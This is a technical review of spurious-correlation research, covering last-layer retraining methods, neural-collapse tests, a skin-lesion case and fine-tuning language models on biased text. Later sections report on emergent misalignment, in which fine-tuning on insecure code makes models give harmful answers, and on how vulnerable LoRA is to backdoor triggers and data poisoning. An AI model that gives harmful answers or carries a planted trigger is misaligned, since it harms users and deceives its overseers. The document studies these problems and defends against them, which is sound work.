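Retraining the last layer with balanced classes requires no group labels, and on two datasets it works about as well as retraining with balanced groups. Group sizes mostly explain why the results differ across datasets. On CivilComments, weighting the two classes equally gives each of the four groups between 19% and 31% of the weight, which is nearly balanced. On CelebA, it raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to only 3%, because nearly all the blond people are women. MultiNLI's classes are already equal, so balancing them changes nothing.

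The Waterbirds validation set splits each bird type equally between the two backgrounds, so bird type and background are uncorrelated even without rebalancing. The 88.0% on Waterbirds therefore does not show that held-out data resembling the training set would help.

Retraining the last layer can help even when the groups aren't equal in size. LaBonte and colleagues started from a balanced set and replaced some of the worst group with other examples of the same class. On CelebA, keeping a quarter of the blond men left 23 of them, with 161 blond women, 92 non-blond men and 92 non-blond women. Averaged over four benchmarks, keeping a quarter of the worst-group examples gave 67% of the fully balanced set's gain over ordinary training. Some of that gain comes from having equal numbers of examples in each class.

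### Replacing group labels with the model's mistakes

A fine-tuned model makes more mistakes on minority groups, so its mistakes on new data can partly replace group labels. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use this idea in a method they call AFR. They fine-tune the network on 80% of the training set and retrain the head on the other 20%, giving example i the weight

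μᵢ = β(yᵢ) · exp(−γ pᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) · exp(−γ pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave to the correct label, and β(y) is one divided by the number of examples in class y. The constant γ sets how much more weight badly predicted examples get. A penalty also keeps the new head close to the old one.

Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird on water and 0.20 for a waterbird on land. With γ = 4, the exponentials are 0.022 and 0.449. The class factor is the same for both, so the bird on land gets 20 times the weight. The training set has about 19 waterbirds on water for each one on land, so the two groups would have almost equal total weight if every image had the same probability as its group's example. On the real data, with γ = 4.4, the four groups' shares of the total weight ranged from 15% to 31%. With γ = 0, AFR only balances the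 classes.

AFR can't balance the groups in CelebA because blond hair is rare, so the model does badly on blond women as well as blond men. Blond women outnumber blond men by 16 to 1, so raising the weight of badly predicted examples raises the women's total weight much more than the men's. Qiu and colleagues also trained a small neural network to find balancing weights from the model's predictions and the class labels, but it failed too. AFR reached 82.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 86% when they used the true group sizes to set the weights.

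SELF, a method from LaBonte and colleagues, compares the fine-tuned model with an earlier checkpoint and selects the held-out examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most. Only these examples need class labels, sometimes as few as 20. SELF then fine-tunes the existing head on them with the classes balanced. On CivilComments this gave 79.1%, while selecting misclassified examples gave 62.7%, perhaps because many of those are too hard or mislabeled.

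However, random selection did nearly as well on some datasets. It gave 80.5% on CivilComments and 80.2% on CelebA, where selection by disagreement gave 83.9%. The random result on CelebA varied by about six points between runs, so the disagreements may account for little of SELF's gain there. They made a bigger difference on MultiNLI, where selection by disagreement gave 70.7% and random selection gave 65.0%.

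Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, select features rather than examples. For each feature and each class, they compute

δ = median activation when the model is wrong − median activation when it is right

For example, a feature that responds to forests is more active in the waterbird images that the model gets wrong. NeuronTune sets every feature with a positive δ to zero and retrains the last layer on class-balanced data. It also chooses between candidate models by the total size of these differences, so it needs no group labels even for tuning.

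| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | Tuning | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | – |
| SELF | Tuning | 93.0 | 83.9 | 70.7 | 79.1 |
| NeuronTune | None | 92.5 | 87.3 | 72.5 | 82.7 |
| DFR, LaBonte and colleagues' version | Fitting and tuning | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 | 81.8 |

The table omits AFR's 68.7% on CivilComments because it comes from the 16-group version. NeuronTune's apparent lead over DFR, achieved without any group labels, depends on which DFR results serve as the baseline. The original DFR reached 88.3% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI, both higher than NeuronTune's results. These NeuronTune results also use half of the validation set to fit the head. When Zheng and colleagues fitted the head on the training set instead, they got 83.1% on CelebA.

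AFR can be tuned with few group labels. On Waterbirds, five labeled validation images were enough to tune it almost perfectly, while DFR overfitted to the same five images and did worse than the model without last-layer retraining. With more labels, DFR overtook AFR on CelebA.

A related method from Zhu and colleagues identifies minority examples more accurately, but it works on frozen CLIP features, so it doesn't repair a fine-tuned model. It removes from the image features the directions that CLIP's text encoder associates with the class names, then trains a classifier on what remains. This classifier has to rely more on the spurious cue, so the examples it misclassifies are likely to be from the minority. On the Waterbirds training set, the method flagged 80% of the worst group, and 44% of the images it flagged belonged to that group. An older method that uses an ordinary classifier's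 mistakes flagged 79% of the group, but only 24% of the images it flagged belonged to it.

The final step trains a linear head to predict both an example's class and whether it was flagged, correcting for the sizes of the resulting groups. Adding up the weights for each class then gives a classifier that predicts only the class.

### Neural collapse or better balance?

LaBonte and colleagues also trained a network on 95% of the data and then a new last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes in both stages. Surprisingly, this beat training on all the data by up to 17 points, even though both parts had the same group imbalance. The method failed only on MultiNLI.

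In December 2025, Hill and colleagues tested a two-part explanation. The first part is neural collapse, in which the features of a class's training examples shrink towards the class average late in training. Majority groups dominate that average, so the head would work best for them. The features of held-out examples should stay spread out, because the network hasn't trained on them. The second part is that gradient descent tends to approach the max-margin classifier, which might work better for minority groups on the uncollapsed features.

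To measure collapse, they used

NC₁ = (1/C) · trace(Σ_within · Σ_between⁺)

where C is the number of classes, the two matrices describe how the features vary within and between classes, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. Full collapse means NC₁ = 0. An exact calculation for a ResNet-50 would need 150 GiB of memory, so they estimated the trace with random vectors, which took 2.3 MiB.

NC₁ did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data stayed within a factor of ten of each other. The new heads were also still some distance from the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin did not predict its test accuracy well, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA, 0.21 to 0.50 on MultiNLI and close to zero on CivilComments.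 These figures are rough because there were only three runs per dataset, but the results supported neither half of the explanation.

Better group balance explained the results much more successfully. In the controlled comparison described earlier, which held the amount of data constant, a new head helped only when its data were better balanced than the training set. For each ratio of minority to majority examples in the held-out data, Hill and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the worst-group accuracies of the refitted and ordinary models:

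| Ratio in the held-out data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.999 | 0.740 |
| 1:10 | 0.950 | 0.929 | 0.999 | 0.757 |
| 1:5 | 0.961 | 0.348 | 0.998 | 0.786 |
| 1:2 | 0.937 | 0.820 | 0.996 | 0.823 |
| 1:1 | 0.898 | 0.834 | 0.995 | 0.871 |

The correlations are high apart from one unexplained dip on CelebA. They are weaker evidence than the controlled comparison because two accuracies can rise and fall together even when the gap between them is large. Balanced groups are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1:1, and Hill and colleagues cite work showing that the best mix for that dataset favors the majority groups.

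They then repeated the test with the benchmarks' natural group ratios, this time taking the held-out Waterbirds images from the training set. Without class balancing, a new head did not outperform ordinary training on any dataset by more than the variation between runs.

Retraining the head could make up for poor class balancing in the first stage. On CelebA, giving more weight to the rarer class throughout training produced very poor worst-group accuracy, but refitting the head raised it to about the level of the best class-balanced network. This accounts for much of the previously unexplained gain from retraining. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the first stage by sampling the rarer class more often, which works badly on CelebA and CivilComments, so they were comparing the new head with a weak baseline.

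Hill and colleagues found the same pattern with a small Swin Transformer on Waterbirds and CelebA. Zhang's (2025) thesis, *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, reaches the same conclusion about group balance, but it isn't independent confirmation because Zhang is one of Hill's co-authors.

Three combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments don't fully fit this explanation, because they still beat every class-balanced network by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may matter. They don't explain exactly how better balance shifts the head's weight from the cue to the core feature.

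### Skin lesions with coloured patches

Le and colleagues tested DFR on a medical dataset in which the model has to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Of the 17,881 benign images, 8,349 show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the 2,513 malignant images do. To fill the missing group, they digitally added patches to 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. The new head learned from a validation set of 240 images, 60 from each group. The accuracies are averages over five runs of a pretrained ResNet-50:

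| Group | Fine-tuned model | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues track the group that had the lowest accuracy before retraining, which gained 21 points. But after retraining, benign lesions without a patch became the worst group. Worst-group accuracy as usually defined, which takes the lowest-scoring group at each point, therefore rose by only 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

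Reliance on the patch may not have caused most of the original error. Adding a patch to malignant images made almost no difference to the fine-tuned model. Only 12% of the training images are malignant, and a head retrained on equal numbers of images from each class will classify more lesions as malignant whether or not it uses the patch.

After DFR, the model does better on patch images from both classes. The added patches may look different from real ones. If they do, the new head could have replaced one spurious cue with another by learning that an artificial patch means cancer.

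Activation maps, which show where in an image the features respond, provide the evidence that the repaired model still uses patches. In some images, the map after DFR still covered the patch, though less strongly than the lesion. DFR had set 96% of the head's weights to zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the features it kept responded only to the lesion, while others responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. A linear head can't use such a feature's response to the lesion without also using its response to the patch, although it may be able to cancel the patch response with another feature.

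Le and colleagues suggest this may happen because logistic regression is bad at picking out the clean features or because fine-tuning did not produce enough of them. They caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the finding may not hold for other datasets. Removing the patch from an image and checking whether the prediction changes would be a more direct test.

### Information that a new head can't recover

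Retraining the head on more data doesn't remove the limit set by the features. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with ImageNet classifiers, which often recognize objects by texture rather than shape. On images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, a ResNet-50 chose the class that matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its head on about 1.2 million ImageNet images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. The original features evidently contained some information about shape, but not enough for a new head to use shape as often as the fully trained network did.

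Learning features from too little data also limits what retraining the last layer can achieve. In the earlier comparison of starting weights, the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds without pretraining stayed close to chance even after its last layer was retrained.

In other cases the features do contain the core information, but so weakly that a small held-out set can't reveal it. Suppose the features have d dimensions with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Only one direction distinguishes the classes, whose averages lie μ above and μ below zero. A simple head multiplies each of n balanced examples by its label (1 or −1) and averages the results. Its accuracy is about

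Φ(μ² / √(μ² + d/n))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The term d/n comes from the noise that the head picks up in all directions. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, this gives:

| Strength of the core direction | Best possible head | Head fitted on 532 examples | Head fitted on 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 3 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 90 |
| μ = 1 | 84 | 68 | 56 |

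The 532 examples match the size of the balanced Waterbirds set. That is plenty when the core direction is strong, but the retrained head loses 16 points when the direction is weak. DFR's penalty on the head's weights reduces the noise if the core information is in a few features, but helps less if it is spread over many. Whitening can stop the penalty from suppressing a weak direction, but it doesn't make up for having too few examples.

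### What the repair reveals about the error

If a retrained head greatly improves worst-group accuracy, the errors it removes came from the old head. But the improvement doesn't prove that fine-tuning left the features unharmed. In Ye and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, retrained heads did well on the fine-tuned features and even better on the pretrained ones.

Failure is harder to interpret. If the held-out data have the same group imbalance as the training set, failure is expected from Hill and colleagues' results, so it isn't evidence against the features. With balanced data, one can refit the head on increasingly large subsets. If accuracy is still rising at the full size, the head needs more examples. If accuracy has levelled off, one can compare it with that of a head trained on the pretrained features. If that head is more accurate, fine-tuning probably damaged the features.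 If its accuracy is low, the pretrained features were poor from the start or a linear head can't use them.

Qiu and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources, with the source as the spurious feature. Its worst-group accuracy was 4.4% after ordinary training and 59.8% after DFR, so the last layer accounted for at least 55 points of the error. The other 40 points could come from damage in fine-tuning, poor pretrained features or the difficulty of the diagnosis, and we can't separate these causes without a score for the pretrained features.

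## Fine-tuning language models on biased text

In the image experiments, fine-tuning starts with a new head, and much of the worst-group error comes from the weights this head learns on biased data. A language model doesn't need a new head, because its last layer already predicts words. A developer can write the task as a prompt and compare the probabilities of answers such as "yes" and "no". Language models are also pretrained on far more subjects than ImageNet covers. Both differences could make biased training data less harmful.

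### Word overlap in sentence pairs

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested RoBERTa-large before any fine-tuning and again after training all its weights on 16 to 512 examples per label. For MultiNLI, they put a blank between the two sentences in each example and compared the probabilities of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" as the missing word.

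The spurious feature is word overlap. In MultiNLI, a second sentence that uses only words from the first usually follows from it, and a small training sample contains few or no exceptions. In the challenge set HANS, half of the pairs are exceptions. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". A model that answers "Yes" whenever the words overlap therefore scores 50% on HANS.

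Utama and colleagues repeated the test on SNLI, a similar dataset, and on QQP, where the task is to spot duplicate questions. Scramble and PAWS are the matching challenge sets. The table gives median scores with 512 training examples per label (F1 scores for QQP and PAWS, accuracy for the others):

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
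| Full fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 88.1 | 50.1 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| Full fine-tuning with a distance penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 87.6 | 55.4 | 81.5 | 37.1 |
| Lowest 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 | 78.6 | 35.6 |
| Full fine-tuning with a new head | 81.4 | 52.6 | 86.5 | 49.8 | 80.9 | 26.8 |

Fine-tuning raised the score on every ordinary test and lowered it on every challenge test. On the hardest part of HANS, the fine-tuned model got nearly all the valid inferences right but fewer than 10% of the invalid ones. The untuned model wasn't good at judging inferences, though, since its 62.6% on HANS is only 13 points above what it would have scored by always answering "Yes".

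The distance penalty resembles L2-SP, but it fades during training:

α · loss + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · ‖W − W₀‖²

The weight α rises from near 0 to near 1, so the penalty dominates early and almost vanishes by the end. The penalty recovered 69% of the lost accuracy on HANS and about a third of the loss on the other two challenge sets, and it lowered accuracy on the ordinary data by less than two points. Freezing 18 layers did slightly better on HANS but reduced accuracy on Scramble.

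Keeping the model's own word predictor helped surprisingly little, improving on a new head by at most three points on the challenge sets. According to the kernel account of LP-FT, a good starting head reduces changes to the features, but a word predictor that gets half of MultiNLI wrong may not be good enough to do this.

Utama and colleagues describe the decline as forgetting and say fine-tuning destroys knowledge from pretraining. But they scored only the model's answers and did not fit a new classifier to its features after fine-tuning, so the model may still represent who paid whom but no longer use it. Ordinary fine-tuning made BERT's features much easier to decode on MultiNLI, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. The penalty's success doesn't show whether the features were lost, because keeping the weights close to their pretrained values preserves both the features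 and the way the model uses them.

### Which of two cues fine-tuning adopts

A 2026 experiment with the language model Qwen3-1.7B measured which feature a classifier learns when two features predict the label equally well. It used 37 features of text, such as language, emotional tone, lying and the presence of a random string. In one case, the training set contained only Spanish code and English prose. Testing the classifier on Spanish prose and English code showed whether it had learned to detect Spanish or code. The experiment covered 663 pairs of features, each with the correlation in both directions.

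For features A and B, let D(A, B) be the classifier's log-odds for following A rather than B, averaged over the two kinds of test passage. A value of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. The experimenters then gave every feature a strength s, choosing the strengths that best fit

D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

across all pairs. The method resembles chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. With one pair left out of the fit, the strengths still predicted its winner 92.4% of the time for full fine-tuning and 96.5% for linear probes.

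The probes took as input the frozen base model's activations, either averaged over the whole passage or from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The rule for probes on image features also applies to the averaging probe. If feature A moves the average activation by a or −a, and B moves it by b or −b, a heavily regularized probe's output on a conflicting passage is proportional to |a|² − |b|², so its prediction matches whichever feature moves the average activation further.

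Fine-tuning follows this rule less closely. The rank correlation between the strengths for the averaged probe and for fine-tuning was 0.63. They differed mostly on safety-related features and inserted marks, such as a random string or a fixed opening sentence. An inserted mark occupies few tokens, so it barely changes the average, but the model learns it easily during fine-tuning. Activation differences at the last token predicted fine-tuning better, with a correlation of 0.85. A developer can therefore predict fairly well before training which cue the model will adopt, provided the activations are measured at the position where the answer forms.

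Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest features. A classifier meant to detect lies will probably learn something else if the lies in its training data share a tone or a format.

A few counterexamples help, as they did for waterbirds on land, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. When the experimenters added a third combination of features to the training set, labeled by the weaker feature, the classifier got the fourth combination right in 69% of cases. This approach failed systematically once the gap in strength between the two features passed about 12.7.

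Naming the intended feature in the prompt also moved the fine-tuned classifier towards that feature in most cases. The averaged probe hardly changed, even though its input included the same instruction. The instruction thus changed the model's answers without much changing how it represented the passage.

An AI system ran most of the experiments. The researcher in charge thought the overall story was about 80% likely to be right but expected at least one conclusion to be wrong. The strengths also measure only how much the fine-tuned model relies on each feature, so a feature it relies on less than another may still be perfectly decodable.

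### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

If an unwanted concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, a developer can try to stop fine-tuning from using it. Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning for this in 2025. During training, it removes the concept's direction u, a vector of length 1, from each activation h:

h ← h − (u · h) u

The later layers then receive no information along u, so they can't learn to rely on it. Someone first has to identify the unwanted direction.

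GRASP, the gradient projection method from *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, leaves the activations alone and restricts the updates in the second of its two LoRA runs. For each adapted weight matrix W, let v be the input direction and u the output direction of the largest component of the first run's update. The second run has to satisfy

uᵀ W v = constant

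To keep to this, GRASP replaces each gradient g with

g − (uᵀ g v) · u vᵀ

This constraint fixes one number per matrix, so a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns keeps more than a million other degrees of freedom. It holds exactly only for plain gradient descent. With AdamW, the weights still changed somewhat along the blocked component, but that component's share of the update was on average 49 times smaller than in ordinary fine-tuning.

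A small example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose a linear model has one core and one spurious feature, both equal to 1 in the only training example, whose target is 1. The core feature's weight starts at 0. The table gives the output on the conflicting example (1, −1), also with target 1:

| Method | Cue's weight starts at 0 | Cue's weight starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0 | −0.5 |
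| Gradient projection | 1 | 0 |
| Ablation during training only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ablation during training and use | 1 | 1 |

Both methods keep the model from acquiring new reliance on the cue. In the second column, gradient projection preserves the model's existing reliance. This is deliberate, because legitimate tasks may depend on that direction, but it is a drawback if the model learned the spurious correlation in pretraining. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, attribute many failures of language models on unfamiliar data to spurious correlations that they learned during pretraining.

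This possibility also complicates the three-way split of the error. All of F − M comes from adaptation when the head is new, but some of it may have existed before fine-tuning if the model uses a pretrained word predictor.

GRASP's main test concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The spurious feature here is a malicious persona that all the training examples share. These are the results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters:

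| Method | Misaligned answers, % | Vulnerable code, % |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| GRASP, two epochs | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, three epochs | 0.0 | 92.3 |

Principal components and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, can both find the unwanted directions. Vulnerable code counts as success because the training data taught it, and the untuned model produced it 39.9% of the time. GRASP kept nearly all task performance. Its lead over the better ablation method in misalignment is small given that the test used 800 answers to only eight questions, and zero misaligned answers in 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

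Gradient projection can fail if it blocks the wrong direction. With a direction derived from labeled answers, misalignment was 0.6% after one epoch but 3.3% after two, apparently because the model had learned other ways to encode the persona.

Two further tests used a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. One trained it on subtly bad medical advice and measured misalignment on other topics. The other used financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning documents, and measured political lean on topics such as healthcare. All the interventions used directions that GRASP had found:

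| Method | Misaligned answers, % | Right-leaning answers, % | Financial content, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 33.6 | 1.69 |
| Plain LoRA fine-tuning | 2.7 | 47.3 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3 | 45.9 | 0.87 |
| Ablation during use only | 0.3 | 41.6 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5 | 39.7 | 0.99 |

GRASP removed more than half of the political drift. Ablation during use produced the lowest misalignment, but the model engaged with only a third of the medical questions. On the financial task, GRASP beat plain fine-tuning but fell well short of the untuned model, so skipping fine-tuning would have been better on both counts.

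All of these scores describe behaviour. They don't show whether plain fine-tuning had erased anything, and every run used LoRA rather than full fine-tuning.

### Low-rank adapters on spurious text

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on CivilComments, using three language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At every LoRA rank from 16 to 256, the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups was close to the gap under full fine-tuning, so limiting the rank during training did little to reduce it.

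Limiting the weight change after full fine-tuning worked much better. Sun and Troitskii used singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into components, then kept only the largest, often just 5% to 20%. The table shows the percentage by which this shrank the group gap. Accuracy fell by less than two points. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset, and the cue in the last three datasets is word overlap.

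| Model | CivilComments | MultiNLI | FEVER | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 68 | 41 | 42 | 45 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 42 | 23 | 34 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 60 | 45 | 44 | 38 |

The procedure needs no group labels, but these figures use the best cutoff for each case, and finding that cutoff requires measuring the gap. Some of the improvement may also come from moving the model back towards its state before fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii did not separate this effect from selective removal of the cue.

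Their result seems to contradict GRASP, which looks for the spurious feature in the largest component of the update, while they find it among the small components. The type of cue may explain the difference. A persona that affects every training example shifts the weights in the same direction each time, so it can dominate the update. Identity mentions in CivilComments are only weakly correlated with toxicity, so they shift the weights much less consistently.

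Results with a perfectly predictive cue fit this explanation. Sun and Troitskii put a marker before every negative film review and no positive ones. Full fine-tuning then cut accuracy on balanced data from about 87% to 51%, and discarding components helped only by undoing the fine-tuning as a whole.

A single misleading word per text can largely determine the predictions of a model fine-tuned with LoRA. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted one date into every training text of one class. When they also inserted a date into every test text, the model assigned 24,686 of 25,000 texts to that class, compared with 14,003 without the manipulation.

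The effect of LoRA rank depended on how conspicuous the cue was. Higher ranks increased reliance on the cue when it was one inserted token per text, but usually reduced reliance when inserted tokens made up 10% of a text. On film reviews, the smallest model gained 20.1 points from the tokens at rank 1 and 7.0 points at rank 64. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained less than one point at every rank. That may understate its reliance, since a model that already gets 96% of clean reviews right can gain at most four points. These comparisons vary the rank but include no fully fine-tuned model, so they can't show that full fine-tuning would be safer, although Salles and colleagues call the vulnerability a weakness of LoRA.

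Whether full fine-tuning or LoRA relies more on a cue probably depends on whether pretraining made that cue prominent. According to *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, full fine-tuning favors simple features, while LoRA favors features that were common in pretraining. In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants a trigger in the training data. The trigger is simple and rare, so LoRA should be less vulnerable to it than full fine-tuning, and *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* reports that it is. The same paper finds LoRA more vulnerable to poisoned data with no specific target. Religion and gender are common subjects in pretraining text, so LoRA would probably still use them as cues on CivilComments.

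### Whether the tuned model still represents the answer

An image classifier turns each picture into one feature vector, which is the obvious place to test for core information. A language model has an internal state for every token at every layer, and a property may be decodable from some of these states but not others. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared linear probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained assistant versions.

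One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Another was to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The table converts some results to AUC, where 50 is chance level and values below 50 mean the model tends to rank the texts in the wrong order. The probe figures for authorship are medians over all models.

| Task and model | Probe | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
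|---|---|---|---|
| Negated statements, OLMo 2 | 100 | 71 | 99 |
| Negated statements, Apertus 1.5 | 100 | 27 | 100 |
| Authorship of textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B | over 99 | 88 | 68 |
| Authorship of newspaper texts, Qwen3 8B | 97 | 40 | 24 |

Although the base models represented the truth of the negated statements perfectly, they answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. For authorship, post-training usually made the answers worse. The correct answer stayed decodable despite these large changes in behaviour.

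Laubrock also tested where the change happened by copying internal states from one version of a model into the other. From the middle layers on, the states at the positions after the text accounted for most or all of the difference, and copying the states of the text itself had little effect. In lower layers, the text states sometimes mattered too. So the part of a language model that acts like a badly weighted head can extend over many layers, and refitting the last layer may not correct all of it.

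Some information faded at the position where the answer forms. In four of the six model families, a newly fitted probe did worse there after post-training on at least one set of texts. Probes from the base model worked almost as well on the post-trained model when applied over the text itself. Probing at the answer position could therefore make the features look damaged even though the information is still available a few tokens earlier.

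Besides studying ordinary post-training, Laubrock tested fine-tuning on biased data. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labeled authorship judgments of news articles. Signs of AI authorship in news can indicate human authorship in short chat messages. Adding the judgments improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook texts but inverted them on the chats, where they followed the predictions of a probe trained on news. Results from probes over the text changed little. The model had adopted a cue that failed outside its training data, but it could still represent what distinguished AI-written chats from human ones.

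That information would be hard to lose, however, because a classifier that only counted words separated the chats better than the typical probe did. A model that still represents which words a text contains therefore keeps most of the information the probe uses. The negated statements are a stricter test because the model has to combine a fact with a negation. Laubrock's training runs also used LoRA, so full fine-tuning on the same news articles might have erased more.
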